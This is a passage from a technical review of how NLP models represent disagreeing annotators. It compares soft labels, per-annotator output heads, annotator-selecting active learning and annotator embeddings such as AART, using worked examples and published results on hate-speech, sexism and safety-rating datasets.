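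A perfect soft-label model would not do worse on unanimous comments, because its best prediction for them is complete certainty. The worse results suggest that the models had trouble telling unanimous comments from contested ones. A soft-label model could always identify the majority's answer and still be unable to tell which comments are contested. Among MuDAS comments with a majority for "not sexist", the average share of votes for "sexist" is about 9%, so this model would predict 9% for all of them. Compared with a confident prediction of 0, that reduces MD on the contested comments from 0.67 to 0.48 and raises it on the unanimous ones from 0 to 0.19. The model would produce the same pattern that Bazaid and Zubiaga found, even though it had learned nothing about where people disagree.

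The models also did poorly when tested directly on detecting disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how well each model's uncertainty ranked contested comments above unanimous ones, using a score (AUROC) that is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. The encoders scored from 0.580 to 0.672, while a simple model based on word counts scored from 0.586 to 0.600. Training on soft labels scored higher than training on majority labels in seven of eight combinations, but by at most 0.039.

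When the models had to mark individual comments as contested, only three results beat simply marking every comment, and all three came from soft-label models that marked too many. On Egyptian comments, AraBERT marked 56% as contested when the true figure was 25%.

How much soft labels hurt performance on unanimous items may depend on the task. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) split items in a similar way and found that soft labels improved the match to human votes on items with disagreement, while on the rest the match was mostly about as good as with majority labels. Disagreement may have been easier to recognise in that data than in Arabic comments about women.

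Even on contested comments, a lower MD doesn't necessarily benefit the dissenter. If one of three annotators called a comment sexist, raising the prediction from 0% to 20% moves it toward that person's label. But if the model had predicted 90%, lowering the prediction to 70% would also reduce MD, and that change benefits the two annotators in the majority.

### Annotator heads and prompts on MuDAS

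Annotator heads had a lower overall MD than majority-label training in all eight combinations, but they did not consistently improve results on contested comments. With training on a single dialect, MD on contested comments rose by 0.075 to 0.135 for both encoders on the Saudi and Egyptian data, while MD on unanimous comments fell clearly only for Egyptian. With training on all three dialects, MARBERT improved on contested comments and AraBERT showed no clear change.

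Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. For the other models, ŝ is a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. For the annotator heads, Bazaid and Zubiaga turned each head's output into a yes or no and used the share of heads that gave "yes". Three heads that lean slightly the same way then produce an estimate of exactly 0 or 1, which helps on unanimous comments and hurts on contested ones. The heads usually agreed, splitting on 21–33% of comments, and their splits poorly predicted which comments had divided the annotators.

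Bazaid and Zubiaga report how often models matched each annotator, but only for majority-label decisions. The Moroccan results are the most informative because those annotators differed most. One labeled 35% of the test comments sexist, while the other two labeled 53% and 54% sexist.

| Model | Annotator with 35% "sexist" | Annotator with 53% "sexist" | Annotator with 54% "sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|
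| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.1% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| AraBERT | 75.5% | 76.3% | 75.3% |
| MARBERT | 69.9% | 71.6% | 72.7% |

GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, received instructions and examples but no further training. It agreed with the outlying annotator about ten percentage points less often than with the other two. But it labeled comments sexist more often than the majority did on every test set, so it would tend to agree more with annotators who used that label freely. Its closer match to the other two annotators is therefore weak evidence that it captured their perspective.

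AraBERT matched the outlying annotator only 2.4 points more often than GPT-5.6 Terra did. Like Model B in the earlier invented comparison, it looks much fairer mainly because it agreed less with everyone else, which narrowed the gap between the outlying annotator and the rest.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also asked language models to imitate one annotator at a time, giving them eight examples of that person's labels. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this reduced errors against annotators' own labels on the Saudi and Egyptian data. On the Moroccan data, where there was most to gain from treating people differently, the error rate rose from 20.6% to 23.7%. Four smaller Arabic-centred models did worse with these prompts in nine of 12 cases. Eight examples may not be enough to show how someone chooses between labels, so the result doesn't rule out the approach.

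With a different prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra estimated how many of the three annotators would call the comment sexist, which is a form of soft label. Its MD improved on every test set, from a range of 0.412–0.568 to 0.359–0.487, and its macro-F1 improved too. But on most test sets, its estimates ranked contested comments no better than the word-count model did.

The smaller models often couldn't do the task. One of them, Fanar, output a number above three for 958 of the 1,347 comments in the combined test set.

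### Choosing who labels the data

If the average is the best prediction, one way to help minority annotators is to change whose labels go into it. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) tried this with soft-label models in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Active learning saves money by choosing which items people label next. Their version also chooses which annotator labels each item, then adds that person's label to the soft label and retrains the model.

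They compared four rules for choosing the annotator:

- **Random choice** picks any available annotator.
- **Label minority** finds the answer that is rarest in the data so far and picks the annotator who has used it most.
- **Semantic diversity** picks the annotator whose previously labelled texts are least like the new one.
- **Representation diversity** summarises each annotator by the texts and labels they have contributed, then picks the one least similar to the others available.

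To see who benefited, van der Meer and colleagues introduced a worst-off score that averages over the lowest tenth of annotators. It appears to be the first in this literature to do so, though Heinisch and colleagues had reported results for the single worst-predicted annotator a year earlier. One version of the new score uses F1, and the other uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an annotator's labels and the predicted distribution. Van der Meer and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members.

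The clearest results came from a version of DICES, the dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, that has 990 conversations with about 73 ratings each. Higher F1 and lower divergence are better.

| Training data | Annotator-level F1 | Worst-off F1 | Item-level divergence | Worst-off divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels at once | 37.1 | 12.3 | 0.105 | 0.479 |
| All labels, added in rounds | 38.4–41.4 | 11.7–13.3 | 0.110–0.112 | 0.425–0.427 |
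| Random choice | 43.2 | 16.7 | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Label minority | 42.4 | 15.5 | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Semantic diversity | 43.9–44.2 | 16.4–18.4 | 0.098–0.103 | 0.447 |
| Representation diversity | 43.1 | 16.9 | 0.142 | 0.370 |

Where the table gives a range, one end comes from choosing conversations at random and the other from choosing them by how uncertain the model was about each one.

Worst-off F1 rose from 12.3 with all the labels to 18.4 with the best method, which used 38% fewer labels. Choosing annotators at random reached 16.7, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on seeking out people with unusual views. The rule that deliberately favoured the rarest answer did slightly worse than random selection.

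The best method's lead over random choice is probably too small to mean much. Each round used 792 conversations, the whole training set, so choosing at random or by uncertainty gave the same conversations. Three of the rules scored the same either way. Semantic diversity scored 16.4 one way and 18.4 the other. That difference is larger than its best lead over random choice and must come from something incidental, perhaps the order in which the rule received the conversations.

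All these scores are also low. If F1 is averaged over the three possible answers, a model that always gave the same answer would score 22 for an annotator who chose that answer half the time.

On a dataset of tweets about moral values, worst-off F1 for judgements about care ranged from 35.1 to 42.3, compared with 37.7 for all the data. The dataset has only 23 annotators, so the lowest tenth is two or three people.

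On the hate-speech dataset, worst-off F1 was 0 for every method. van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to strong disagreement and say that the worst-off annotators always disagreed with the model's top answer. Scarce test labels are at least as good an explanation. The dataset has about 58,000 labels from 7,807 people, and a tenth of the items went into the test set, so most of the tested annotators have one or two test labels. If the labels were spread randomly across annotators, even a model with 80% accuracy for everyone would get every test label wrong for about one tested annotator in seven, so the lowest tenth would score 0. Worst-off F1 was also 0 for every method on judgements of how respectful a comment was, even though annotators agreed more on those.

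### Whether flatter predictions explain the gain

Representation diversity had by far the best worst-off divergence on DICES, at 0.370 compared with 0.479 for all the data, but the worst item-level divergence, at 0.142 compared with 0.105. A model can get both results by spreading its probability more evenly over the answers, without predicting anyone's opinion better.

Suppose 80% of annotators call every conversation safe and 20% call every one unsafe. An accurate soft-label model predicts 80% safe. A flatter model predicts 65%. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergences are:

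| Prediction | From a dissenter's label | From a majority annotator's label | From the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% safe, 20% unsafe | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 65% safe, 35% unsafe | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The flatter prediction lowers the divergence for the worst-off annotators but fits the item's label distribution less well. Its top answer is still "safe" for everyone, so the dissenters' accuracy is zero with either prediction.

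Several results from van der Meer and colleagues fit this explanation. For each conversation, they classified the entropy of the labels each rule had collected as low, medium or high, and did the same for the entropy of all the labels. By the end of training, the two categories matched for 57–64% of conversations under the other rules but for only 17% under representation diversity, which had made the votes look more divided than they were. These figures describe the training labels, not the predictions, but soft-label training moves predictions toward its targets, so flatter targets should produce flatter predictions.

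The F1 scores support the same reading. Representation diversity had a worst-off F1 of 16.9, almost the same as the 16.7 for random choice, even though its worst-off divergence was much lower. If it had taught the model which conversations dissenters found unsafe, the model's top answers should have matched theirs more often. On the dehumanisation judgements in the hate-speech data, selecting annotators reduced the worst-off divergence from 0.547 to as little as 0.478, but worst-off F1 stayed at 0. That F1 is hard to interpret because test labels were scarce.

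van der Meer and colleagues also observed that the worst-off divergence tended to get worse as training went on. They explain that a model which fits the full distribution gives dissenting answers only their proportional share of the probability. A model at an early stage, with less idea of what most people think, can therefore look kinder to dissenters on this measure than one that has learned the distribution well.

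Some of the improvement may not come from the choice of annotators. The models trained on nearly all the labels in rounds had a worst-off divergence of about 0.43, compared with 0.479 for the model trained on all the labels at once. Their data were almost the same, but the models trained in rounds also had a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times lower. Training choices alone can evidently change this score by about 0.05, more than the gap between random choice and training on all the labels at once.

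A moderator might prefer flatter predictions because they leave some doubt about a comment that a minority finds harmful. But they would leave the same doubt about comments nobody objects to. Van der Meer and colleagues also warn that rules that seek out diverse labels can be too sensitive to tiny minorities or noise.

### Little later use of the worst-off score

Later research has focused more on selecting annotators than on the score. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), a review, discusses van der Meer and colleagues' work as a way to balance perspectives when deciding whom to ask. Ignatev and colleagues use annotator-level F1, which doesn't single out the annotators whose labels are predicted worst. Bazaid and Zubiaga had only three annotators per dialect, too few to report a score for the lowest tenth, but they could have reported the worst-predicted annotator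 for each training method.

Ignatev and colleagues could not calculate annotator-level scores for one of the systems they compared with theirs, because its developers hadn't released its predictions for individual annotators. Soft-label models avoid this problem because they make the same prediction for every annotator. Anyone with the predictions and the original table of labels can calculate how well they fit each annotator.

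## A separate output for each annotator

Unlike a soft-label model, a model with annotator heads can predict "fine" for Ana and "toxic" for Dev on the same joke. But most published tests merge the heads' predictions into one answer before scoring them, so they reveal little about how well Dev's head predicts Dev's labels.

### From one text to many predictions

Davani and colleagues built the version that most later work follows. The encoder, BERT, turns item i into a vector h_i of 768 numbers, which is the same for every annotator. Each head then applies its own weights to that vector. Head j gives the probabilities

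q_ij = softmax(W_j h_i + b_j)

For each possible answer, W_j has 768 weights and b_j has one constant. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training counts only the labels that exist. If A_i is the set of people who labelled item i, and q_ij(y_ij) is the probability that head j gave to annotator j's actual answer, then

loss = −Σ_i Σ_{j in A_i} log q_ij(y_ij)

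Ana, Carla and Dev labelled comment 4, the joke about a foreign name, so training on it updates their three heads but not Ben's or Eli's. Training also adjusts the encoder, using the errors from all three heads.

For a new item, every head makes a prediction and the majority answer becomes the output. The vote includes heads for people who never read the item, because the model has no information about who labelled it. In one of Davani and colleagues' examples, all the annotators who read the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labelled it hateful, but only eight of the 18 heads predicted that label, so the model's output was "not hate".

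Adding a head for each annotator adds little training time. On the Gab Hate Corpus, the hate-speech dataset with 18 annotators, the model with separate heads took 22.3 minutes to train, compared with 20.5 for a model with a single output. Training a separate copy of BERT for each annotator took 158.4 minutes.

### 1,538 parameters and 40 labels

A head with two possible answers has 2 × 768 weights and two constants, or 1,538 parameters. Annotators in the sentiment data described earlier gave 40 labels on average, so a head for an annotator with that many labels has about 38 parameters per label.

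Only the difference between the two answers' scores affects the prediction, which leaves 769 numbers that matter. A linear rule in 768 dimensions can reproduce any pattern of labels on up to 769 items, unless the items' vectors line up in special ways, so the head can still fit almost any set of 40 labels perfectly, including random clicks. A perfect fit to the training labels would therefore not be evidence that the head had found a pattern in the annotator's views.

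The problem is somewhat smaller than the parameter count suggests. BERT has already learned much about language, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data, before a head can memorise much. But stopping early may also leave a head with few labels close to its random starting weights. In the simplest form of training, with the encoder held fixed, each step changes the head's weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the vectors for comments that the annotator labelled. Eli's head would learn only from the vector for one film review, so it would learn little that applies to jokes about foreigners.

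In this design, the majority influences Eli's head through the encoder, not by pulling it directly toward the average of the other heads. If most annotators treat jokes about foreigners like any other jokes, training may give the two kinds of joke similar vectors. Dev's head could then separate them poorly, however many labels he supplied, because it can use only the distinctions that the encoder keeps. Xu and Jurgens say that heads have an important limitation when a large pool of annotators supplies few labels per person, and that annotator embeddings ease it.

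### What the first results measured

Davani and colleagues compared heads with a majority-vote model on the Gab Hate Corpus. A vote across the heads had an F1 of 59.5 against the majority label, compared with 57.3 for the majority-vote model. Against annotators' individual labels, the heads' F1 was 63.2.

The second result does not show that heads represent individuals better, because Davani and colleagues never scored the majority-vote model on individual labels. They also point out that 63.2 and 57.3 come from different tasks. They pooled the individual labels instead of scoring dissenting annotators separately. Annotators agreed unanimously on about three-quarters of the posts in this dataset, so a model could match many individual labels without learning anything about dissent.

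The results were less encouraging on the emotion data, where some annotators had labeled far more than others. With all 82 annotators, the vote across heads beat the majority-vote model on only two of six emotions. Some heads had no positive examples of an emotion to learn from. Davani and colleagues then kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, which left the other 29 without a head. In that version, the vote across heads beat the majority-vote model on four emotions, each time by less than one point.

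Davani and colleagues suggest that future systems might use only the best-performing heads. They also warn that choosing heads to improve accuracy on the majority label could exclude the annotators who disagree most. Dev's head would be among the first removed, even if it predicted Dev's labels perfectly.

Heads did better at showing which posts divide people. Davani and colleagues measured how much the heads' predictions varied on each post, and this variation tracked human disagreement more closely than the usual estimates of a model's uncertainty. In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) found the same advantage when they used heads to choose which labels to collect next, although the heads predicted the majority label no better than the best single-output model.

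The variation across heads, like a soft label, shows that a post is divisive but not who objects to it. Heads may not be necessary for finding divisive posts. Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the heads.

### Higher confidence on disputed labels

*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems more promising for dissenters. It used DisCo, a model that takes an annotator and an item as input instead of giving each annotator a head. The paper defines the model's confidence in a label as the average of the probabilities the model assigned to that label after each of five passes through the training data.

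Across all three datasets, DisCo was less confident in labels that differed from the majority's than in labels that matched it. The reverse was true only on texts where a model trained on majority labels had less than 0.5 confidence in the majority's answer.

Part of that reversal follows from how they selected the texts. Two of the datasets allow only two answers, so if the majority-label model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.3, it must give the minority's answer 0.7. Any other model that processes the text in a similar way will also favour the minority's answer, even if it ignores who the annotator is. Anand and colleagues suggest that the majority label is wrong in many of these cases. DisCo may have detected questionable majority labels without learning the dissenters' views.

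Confidence is also a poor measure of how well a model fits an annotator. As with soft labels, a model can give a dissenter's answer a much higher probability than before and still predict the wrong label. Anand and colleagues measured confidence on labels used in training, so a model can raise it by memorising those labels without getting better at predicting the dissenter's labels for new items.

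Another check by Anand and colleagues comes closer to testing whether DisCo distinguishes between annotators. For each contested text, they changed only the annotator and counted how many different answers the model gave with more than 0.5 confidence. In the two datasets with two possible answers, it gave only one answer confidently for more than half of the contested texts, and both for a sizeable minority. In the third, where annotators averaged 17 labels each, it gave more than one answer confidently for only about 12%. This check also used training labels, so predictions for new texts could well be less varied.

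### Three models on HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues ran the most direct recent comparison of majority labels, soft labels and heads. They trained the same version of BERT in all three ways on HateXplain, which contains 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The third model had 106 heads, one for every annotator with at least 50 training posts. With three possible labels, each head had 2,307 parameters.

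They averaged the probabilities from all 106 heads to get one answer per post. They attribute this step to Davani and colleagues, who took a vote instead. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the majority label. "Boundary posts" are contested posts on which every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive".

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Heads, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
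| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Agreement with a minority label on contested posts | 0.291 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Accuracy on contested posts with an "offensive" majority | 0.454 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Heads had the highest accuracy on unanimous posts and the lowest on contested ones. They agreed with a minority label 1.6 percentage points more often than the majority-label model did, a difference of about 15 of the 950 contested test posts. The very small p-values that Muhumuza and colleagues report for accuracy on contested posts come from comparing those posts with unanimous ones, so they do not show that heads did significantly worse than the majority-label model.

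The paper says about 70% of predictions on contested posts match the majority label, which is inconsistent with the accuracies of 55–58%. Another 29–31% match the minority label, and the remaining 12–15% match no annotator's label.

The same figures give a rough idea of how well each model served individuals. If every contested post split two to one, a prediction that matches the majority is right for two people and one that matches the minority is right for one:

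share of individual labels matched = (2 × accuracy + minority agreement) / 3

That comes to 48.3% for majority labels, 48.7% for soft labels and 46.6% for heads. When unanimous posts are included, all three models match about 64–65% of individual labels. Averaged heads therefore seem to serve annotators overall about as well as the other two models do, although they are the least accurate on contested posts.

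The steep fall on "offensive" posts is harder to explain, because averaging should often favour a middle category, which may be the second choice of both strict and lenient annotators. The heads may have had too few examples. If an annotator's labels followed the proportions of majority labels in the test set, only about 14 of 50 posts would be labelled "offensive".

### Whether the dissenters misread the posts

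If minority labels were mostly mistakes, a model would have little to recover. HateXplain offers an unusual way to examine this because annotators highlighted the words that justified their decisions. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights on boundary posts, which made up 42.6% of the contested test posts. For each pair of annotators, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both people highlighted divided by the number that either highlighted:

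J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Of the pairs who chose different labels, 58.2% had a similarity of at least 0.5, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Average similarity was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.586) and pairs who agreed (0.568), and the difference was not statistically significant.

This makes careless reading a less likely explanation for most of these disagreements. Two people who highlight the same slur have probably both noticed what matters in the post, and may differ on how severe language must be before it counts as hate speech. But someone who misunderstood the definition of "hate speech" could highlight the right words and still choose the wrong label. A slur is also so obvious that even an inattentive annotator might highlight it. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that some two-to-one splits may come from one person's mistake.

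### How averaging discards a dissent

Suppose Dev's head has learned that he objects to jokes about foreigners. It gives comment 4 a 0.95 probability of being "toxic", while the heads for Ana, Ben, Carla and Eli each give it 0.10. The average is (0.95 + 4 × 0.10) / 5 = 0.27, so the model labels the comment "fine", even though Dev's head predicted his label correctly.

More generally, let m be the share of heads that dissent, v the probability they give to the dissenting answer and u the probability that the other heads give it. Then

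average probability = m v + (1 − m) u

With v at 0.95 and u at 0.10, the dissenting answer wins a two-way choice only if more than 47% of the heads support it. In a pool of 106 heads, one head moves the average by less than one percentage point, even if it switches from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other.

Voting has much the same effect as averaging, though the two can produce different labels. If two heads give "toxic" 0.95 and three give it 0.40, the vote is "fine", but the average is 0.62, which makes the label "toxic". Averaging can help a confident minority when the other heads are unsure, but it does little for Dev if they are confident too.

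The full invented table shows how much a test can miss. Suppose one model's heads match all 18 labels and another model's heads all copy the majority vote, which for simplicity counts only the people who labelled each comment.

| Model | Dev's head against Dev's labels | Vote against Dev's labels | Vote against majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every head matches its annotator | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
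| Every head copies the majority | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 |

Anyone who saw only the votes would conclude that the two models were equally good, and that neither had learned anything about Dev.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot recover what the majority vote discards, and that the way people annotate has to change instead, for example by rating harm on a scale. Their experiment doesn't establish this. Their main measure is agreement with the majority label, which counts every recovered dissent as an error. Agreement with minority labels is more relevant, but they calculated it after averaging. Annotators with fewer than 50 training posts had no head, so the test also excludes many of the people whose labels are likely to be hardest to predict.

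The heads may have learned something about dissent, since their average was less confident. An average becomes less confident when the heads' predictions differ, but also when each head's own confidence is low, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can obscure minority predictions. They suggest jury learning, in which the user of a model chooses whose predicted labels count, as a stronger test, but HateXplain lacks the demographic information needed to choose juries by group. A simpler test would have been to compare each head's predictions with its own annotator's test labels, using the annotator identities they already needed to train the heads. The experiment shows that averaged heads do not give better single answers on contested posts, but it cannot show whether Dev's head would have predicted Dev's labels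 correctly.

### Heads scored against their own annotators

Heinisch and colleagues made that comparison on their three argument-quality tasks. They tested heads alongside the recommender-style models described earlier and scored each head against its own annotator. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Average annotator, majority-vote model | Average annotator, heads | Worst-predicted annotator, majority-vote model | Worst-predicted annotator, heads |
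|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 53.8 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 44.2 |
| Validity | 47.6 | 53.8 | 37.0 | 43.7 |
| Novelty | 43.5 | 47.0 | 38.2 | 45.4 |

Heads helped both the average and the worst-predicted annotator on two tasks and hurt both on the third, concreteness. The gains in the average are uncertain because scores varied a lot between runs. On validity, the gain of 6.2 points is about two standard errors. The loss on concreteness is smaller but clearer, at nearly four standard errors. All five annotators had labelled all 788 training texts for concreteness, so the loss there can't be due to some annotators labelling far fewer texts than others.

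These results rule out the strongest reading of the HateXplain study, since heads can improve predictions even for the annotator whose labels a model predicts worst. They don't show that heads help dissenters in particular, because that annotator may not be a dissenter and may be a different person under each model.

In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) compared heads with a model that saw only the text, scoring predictions of individual labels in seven datasets. Heads did better on four datasets, by up to 3.1 points of F1, and worse on three, by up to 5.1 points. The two models used different encoders on the English datasets, which may account for some of these differences. A simpler model that added a learned token for each annotator to the text beat the heads on all seven datasets.

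Sarumi and colleagues also scored the same models against the majority label, using the most common predicted label for each item, and the rankings changed. Heads were the best of five methods at predicting the majority's view of whether a text expressed anger or joy, but were never the best at predicting individual labels. Majority-label scores therefore don't reliably show which model represents annotators best, which is a serious problem for the many papers that report only those scores.

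Heads did particularly badly on a small set of Arabic tweets about misogyny and sexism. The conditions had seemed ideal, since the three annotators described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, and each labelled every tweet. Sarumi and colleagues found that heads scored 56.6 on individual labels, against 61.7 for the text-only model. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, had already obtained poor results on the same tweets, although they scored only the combined predictions. They suspect that 657 training tweets were too few, since Davani and colleagues had worked with tens of thousands of items. Heads may be unable to learn even clear differences of opinion from a small dataset, even if every annotator labels every item.

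### Merging annotators before the vote

Some researchers deal with small numbers of labels by having several annotators share a head. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group annotators who tend to agree, take a majority vote within each group and train a model to predict each group's answer. They tested this on 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, which had 11 annotators, macro-F1 rose from 25.1 with a head for each annotator to 62.5 with a head for each of three groups.

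Belay and colleagues took another vote across the groups and scored the result against the majority label, so the improvement doesn't show that the groups' own views became easier to predict. A dissenter can be outvoted first within their group and then by the other groups. But grouping can also give a small minority more influence. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, the smallest group supplied about 7% of the labels but had one of the three votes.

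## Annotator embeddings and the pull toward the average

Annotator embeddings need fewer labels per person than separate heads, because annotators share one output layer and differ only in their vectors. For annotators with few labels, the model's predictions then rely mostly on what it learned from other people. Whether this works for Dev depends on what his vector can change and how strongly training pulls it toward the average.

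### How AART works

Mokhberian and colleagues call their model AART, short for Annotator Aware Representations for Texts. A text encoder turns item i into a vector e_i. Annotator j has a vector f_j of the same length, which starts out random. The model adds the two vectors and passes the sum through a layer that is the same for all annotators:

scores = W(e_i + f_j) + b

As with annotator heads, softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the encoder, the shared layer and the annotator vectors to minimise

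loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ_j ‖f_j‖ + α Σ_{j,j'} C(j, j')

The cross-entropy compares each prediction with that annotator's own label. The second term penalises long annotator vectors, which discourages the model from fitting the quirks of a handful of labels. The third is a contrastive term, which places annotators who agree close together. For two annotators j and j' who gave the same text the same label, it is

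C(j, j') = −log [ exp(−‖f_j − f_j'‖² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−‖f_j − f_k‖² / τ) ]

Here k runs over j' and the annotators who disagreed with j, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The term gets smaller as f_j moves toward f_j' and away from the others. On comment 4, the joke about a foreign name, Ana and Carla both answered "fine", so training pulls their vectors together and pushes them away from Dev's.

The contrastive term made little difference on two of the three datasets that Mokhberian and colleagues used. On the third, which concerns irony, the model sometimes failed to learn the task without the term. Annotator-level F1 on that dataset averaged 59.7 with the term and 56.5 without it, and varied far more between runs without it.

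### One number for each annotator

The shared layer is linear, so the scores split into two parts:

W(e_i + f_j) + b = (W e_i + b) + W f_j

The first part depends only on the text and the second only on the annotator. With two possible answers, all that matters is the difference between their scores. If u_i is the text's share of that difference and t_j is the annotator's, then

log-odds of "toxic" = u_i + t_j

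The annotator vector therefore adds the same constant, t_j, to every comment's score. t_j is high for a strict annotator and low for a lenient one, but the model ranks the comments in the same order for both. f_j may contain 768 numbers, but they affect the prediction only through t_j. A head has 769 numbers that affect the prediction, which explains much of why AART performs better when labels are scarce.

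A constant can't represent Dev's view. Ana called the swearing at a referee toxic and the joke about an accent fine. To match her labels, u_1 + t_Ana must be positive and u_2 + t_Ana must be negative, so u_1 must be larger than u_2. Dev gave the opposite labels, so matching his requires u_2 to be larger than u_1. No encoder can satisfy both conditions, however many labels Ana and Dev supply. If the model ranks comments as the majority does, Dev's constant works like a personal cut-off on a soft-label model, which could match only three of his five labels.

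The annotator's vector can represent slightly more when there are more answer options. On a five-point scale, it can shift four differences between options instead of the one available with two options, so it can represent someone who avoids the extremes. It still can't represent someone who judges one kind of content differently.

This argument depends on the depth of the classifier. Mokhberian and colleagues describe a single fully connected layer, and say that the corresponding layer in their majority-label model performs a linear transformation. With a non-linear hidden layer, the annotator's effect on the prediction could vary with the text. Multiplying the two vectors instead of adding them, as many recommender systems do, would also allow this. AART was inspired by the way language models add a vector for each word's position, but language models add these vectors before many non-linear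 layers, whereas AART adds the annotator vector after the encoder has finished.

They also tried appending a unique code for each annotator to the text vector, and this performed worse. Like AART, this design adds a constant for each person when the output layer is linear, so in principle it can make exactly the same predictions. This suggests that AART outperforms it because of how the two versions train, not because AART's vectors can express more.

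Another of their experiments seems at first to contradict the derivation. They added 16 artificial annotators to each dataset. Eight always gave the majority label, the other eight always gave a different one, and each labelled an eighth of the items. In a two-dimensional map of the trained vectors, the two groups were clearly separated, and the real annotators were also spread out by how often they agreed with the majority.

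The vectors reflect dissent, but the contrastive term could separate the two sets by itself, whether or not the classifier can use the difference. To predict someone who always contradicts the majority, a model has to reverse the order of the comments, which adding a constant to every score can't do. If the majority calls 30% of comments toxic, the contrarian calls the other 70% toxic. A model that ranks comments perfectly by the majority's view then predicts the contrarian best by labeling every comment toxic.

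### How shrinkage affects dissenters

Even for strictness, which a constant can represent, scarce labels cause trouble. The effect is easiest to see with a simpler estimate, the share of comments that a person calls toxic. Let ȳ be that share among someone's n labels, and m the share in the whole population. Suppose a model chooses the estimate r that minimises

Σ_i (y_i − r)² + k(r − m)²

where y_i is 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "fine". The first term measures how badly r fits the person's own labels, and the second penalises distance from the population average. Setting the derivative to zero gives

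r = w ȳ + (1 − w) m, with w = n / (n + k)

The penalty works like adding k labels, each equal to the population's average, to every annotator's record. An annotator with few labels therefore gets an estimate close to that average, and the estimate moves toward their own record as they label more.

This is only an analogy for AART's length penalty. When f_j is zero, AART predicts annotator j's labels using only the shared part of the model, so penalizing the length of f_j pulls j's predictions toward the shared ones. Each additional label from j strengthens the pull away from them. Xu and Jurgens make a similar comparison when they class annotator embeddings as partial pooling, the statistical term for estimates that lie between treating everyone alike and treating everyone separately.

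AART's penalty, as the paper writes it, uses the length of the annotator's vector, not its square. A squared penalty weakens as the vector gets shorter, but this one pulls equally hard at any length, so it can hold a vector near zero until the labels supply enough evidence to move it. The researchers also tried setting the penalty's weight, λ, to zero, so some of their results may not use the penalty. Even without it, the contrastive term and the shared encoder can draw annotators together.

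Suppose k is 20 and the population calls 30% of comments toxic. In the long run, a dissenter would call 70% toxic and a conformist 32%. The table gives the expected estimate for each person, and the typical (root-mean-square) error when the model uses only that person's labels and when it shrinks the estimate toward the population's rate.

| Annotator | Labels | Weight w | Expected estimate | Typical error, own labels only | Typical error, with shrinkage |
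|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter (0.70) | 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Dissenter (0.70) | 180 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Conformist (0.32) | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Conformist (0.32) | 180 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With five labels, shrinkage cuts the conformist's typical error by about four-fifths and raises the dissenter's by more than half. The systematic part of the error is

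expected estimate − true rate = (1 − w)(m − true rate)

so it is a product of how scarce the labels are and how far the person is from the average. If either is close to zero, the error nearly vanishes. Scarce data therefore does most harm to people whose views are unusual, and shrinkage does a great deal of good to everyone else. At five labels it improves the estimate for anyone whose true rate is between about 0.12 and 0.57.

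That is why ordinary tuning favours the pull toward the average. If individual rates follow a bell curve, the best k is the variance of a single label divided by the variance of the rates between people. A k of 20 is right for a pool whose rates have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The dissenter is four standard deviations from the middle of that pool, but when someone has only five labels, luck usually explains such a record better than conviction does. The formula goes wrong when the pool is a large group with a small, distinct one beside it. If an evaluator picks k by average error, the small group will have little effect on the choice. Mokhberian and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best annotator-level F1, which counts dissenters only in proportion to their number.

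More labels remove shrinkage, but a constant for each annotator can still represent only how strict that annotator is overall. In the invented table, Dev called 60% of the comments he labeled toxic, while Ana, Ben and Carla each called 50% toxic. Even a perfect estimate of Dev's strictness would show only that he is slightly stricter than they are, not what he objects to.

### AART's audit of dissenting and sparse annotators

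Mokhberian and colleagues went further than most researchers by checking the fit for two kinds of minority annotator separately. They used three datasets:

- offensive tweets, with 819 annotators who gave 60 labels each on average;
- ironic replies, with 74 annotators and 192 labels each;
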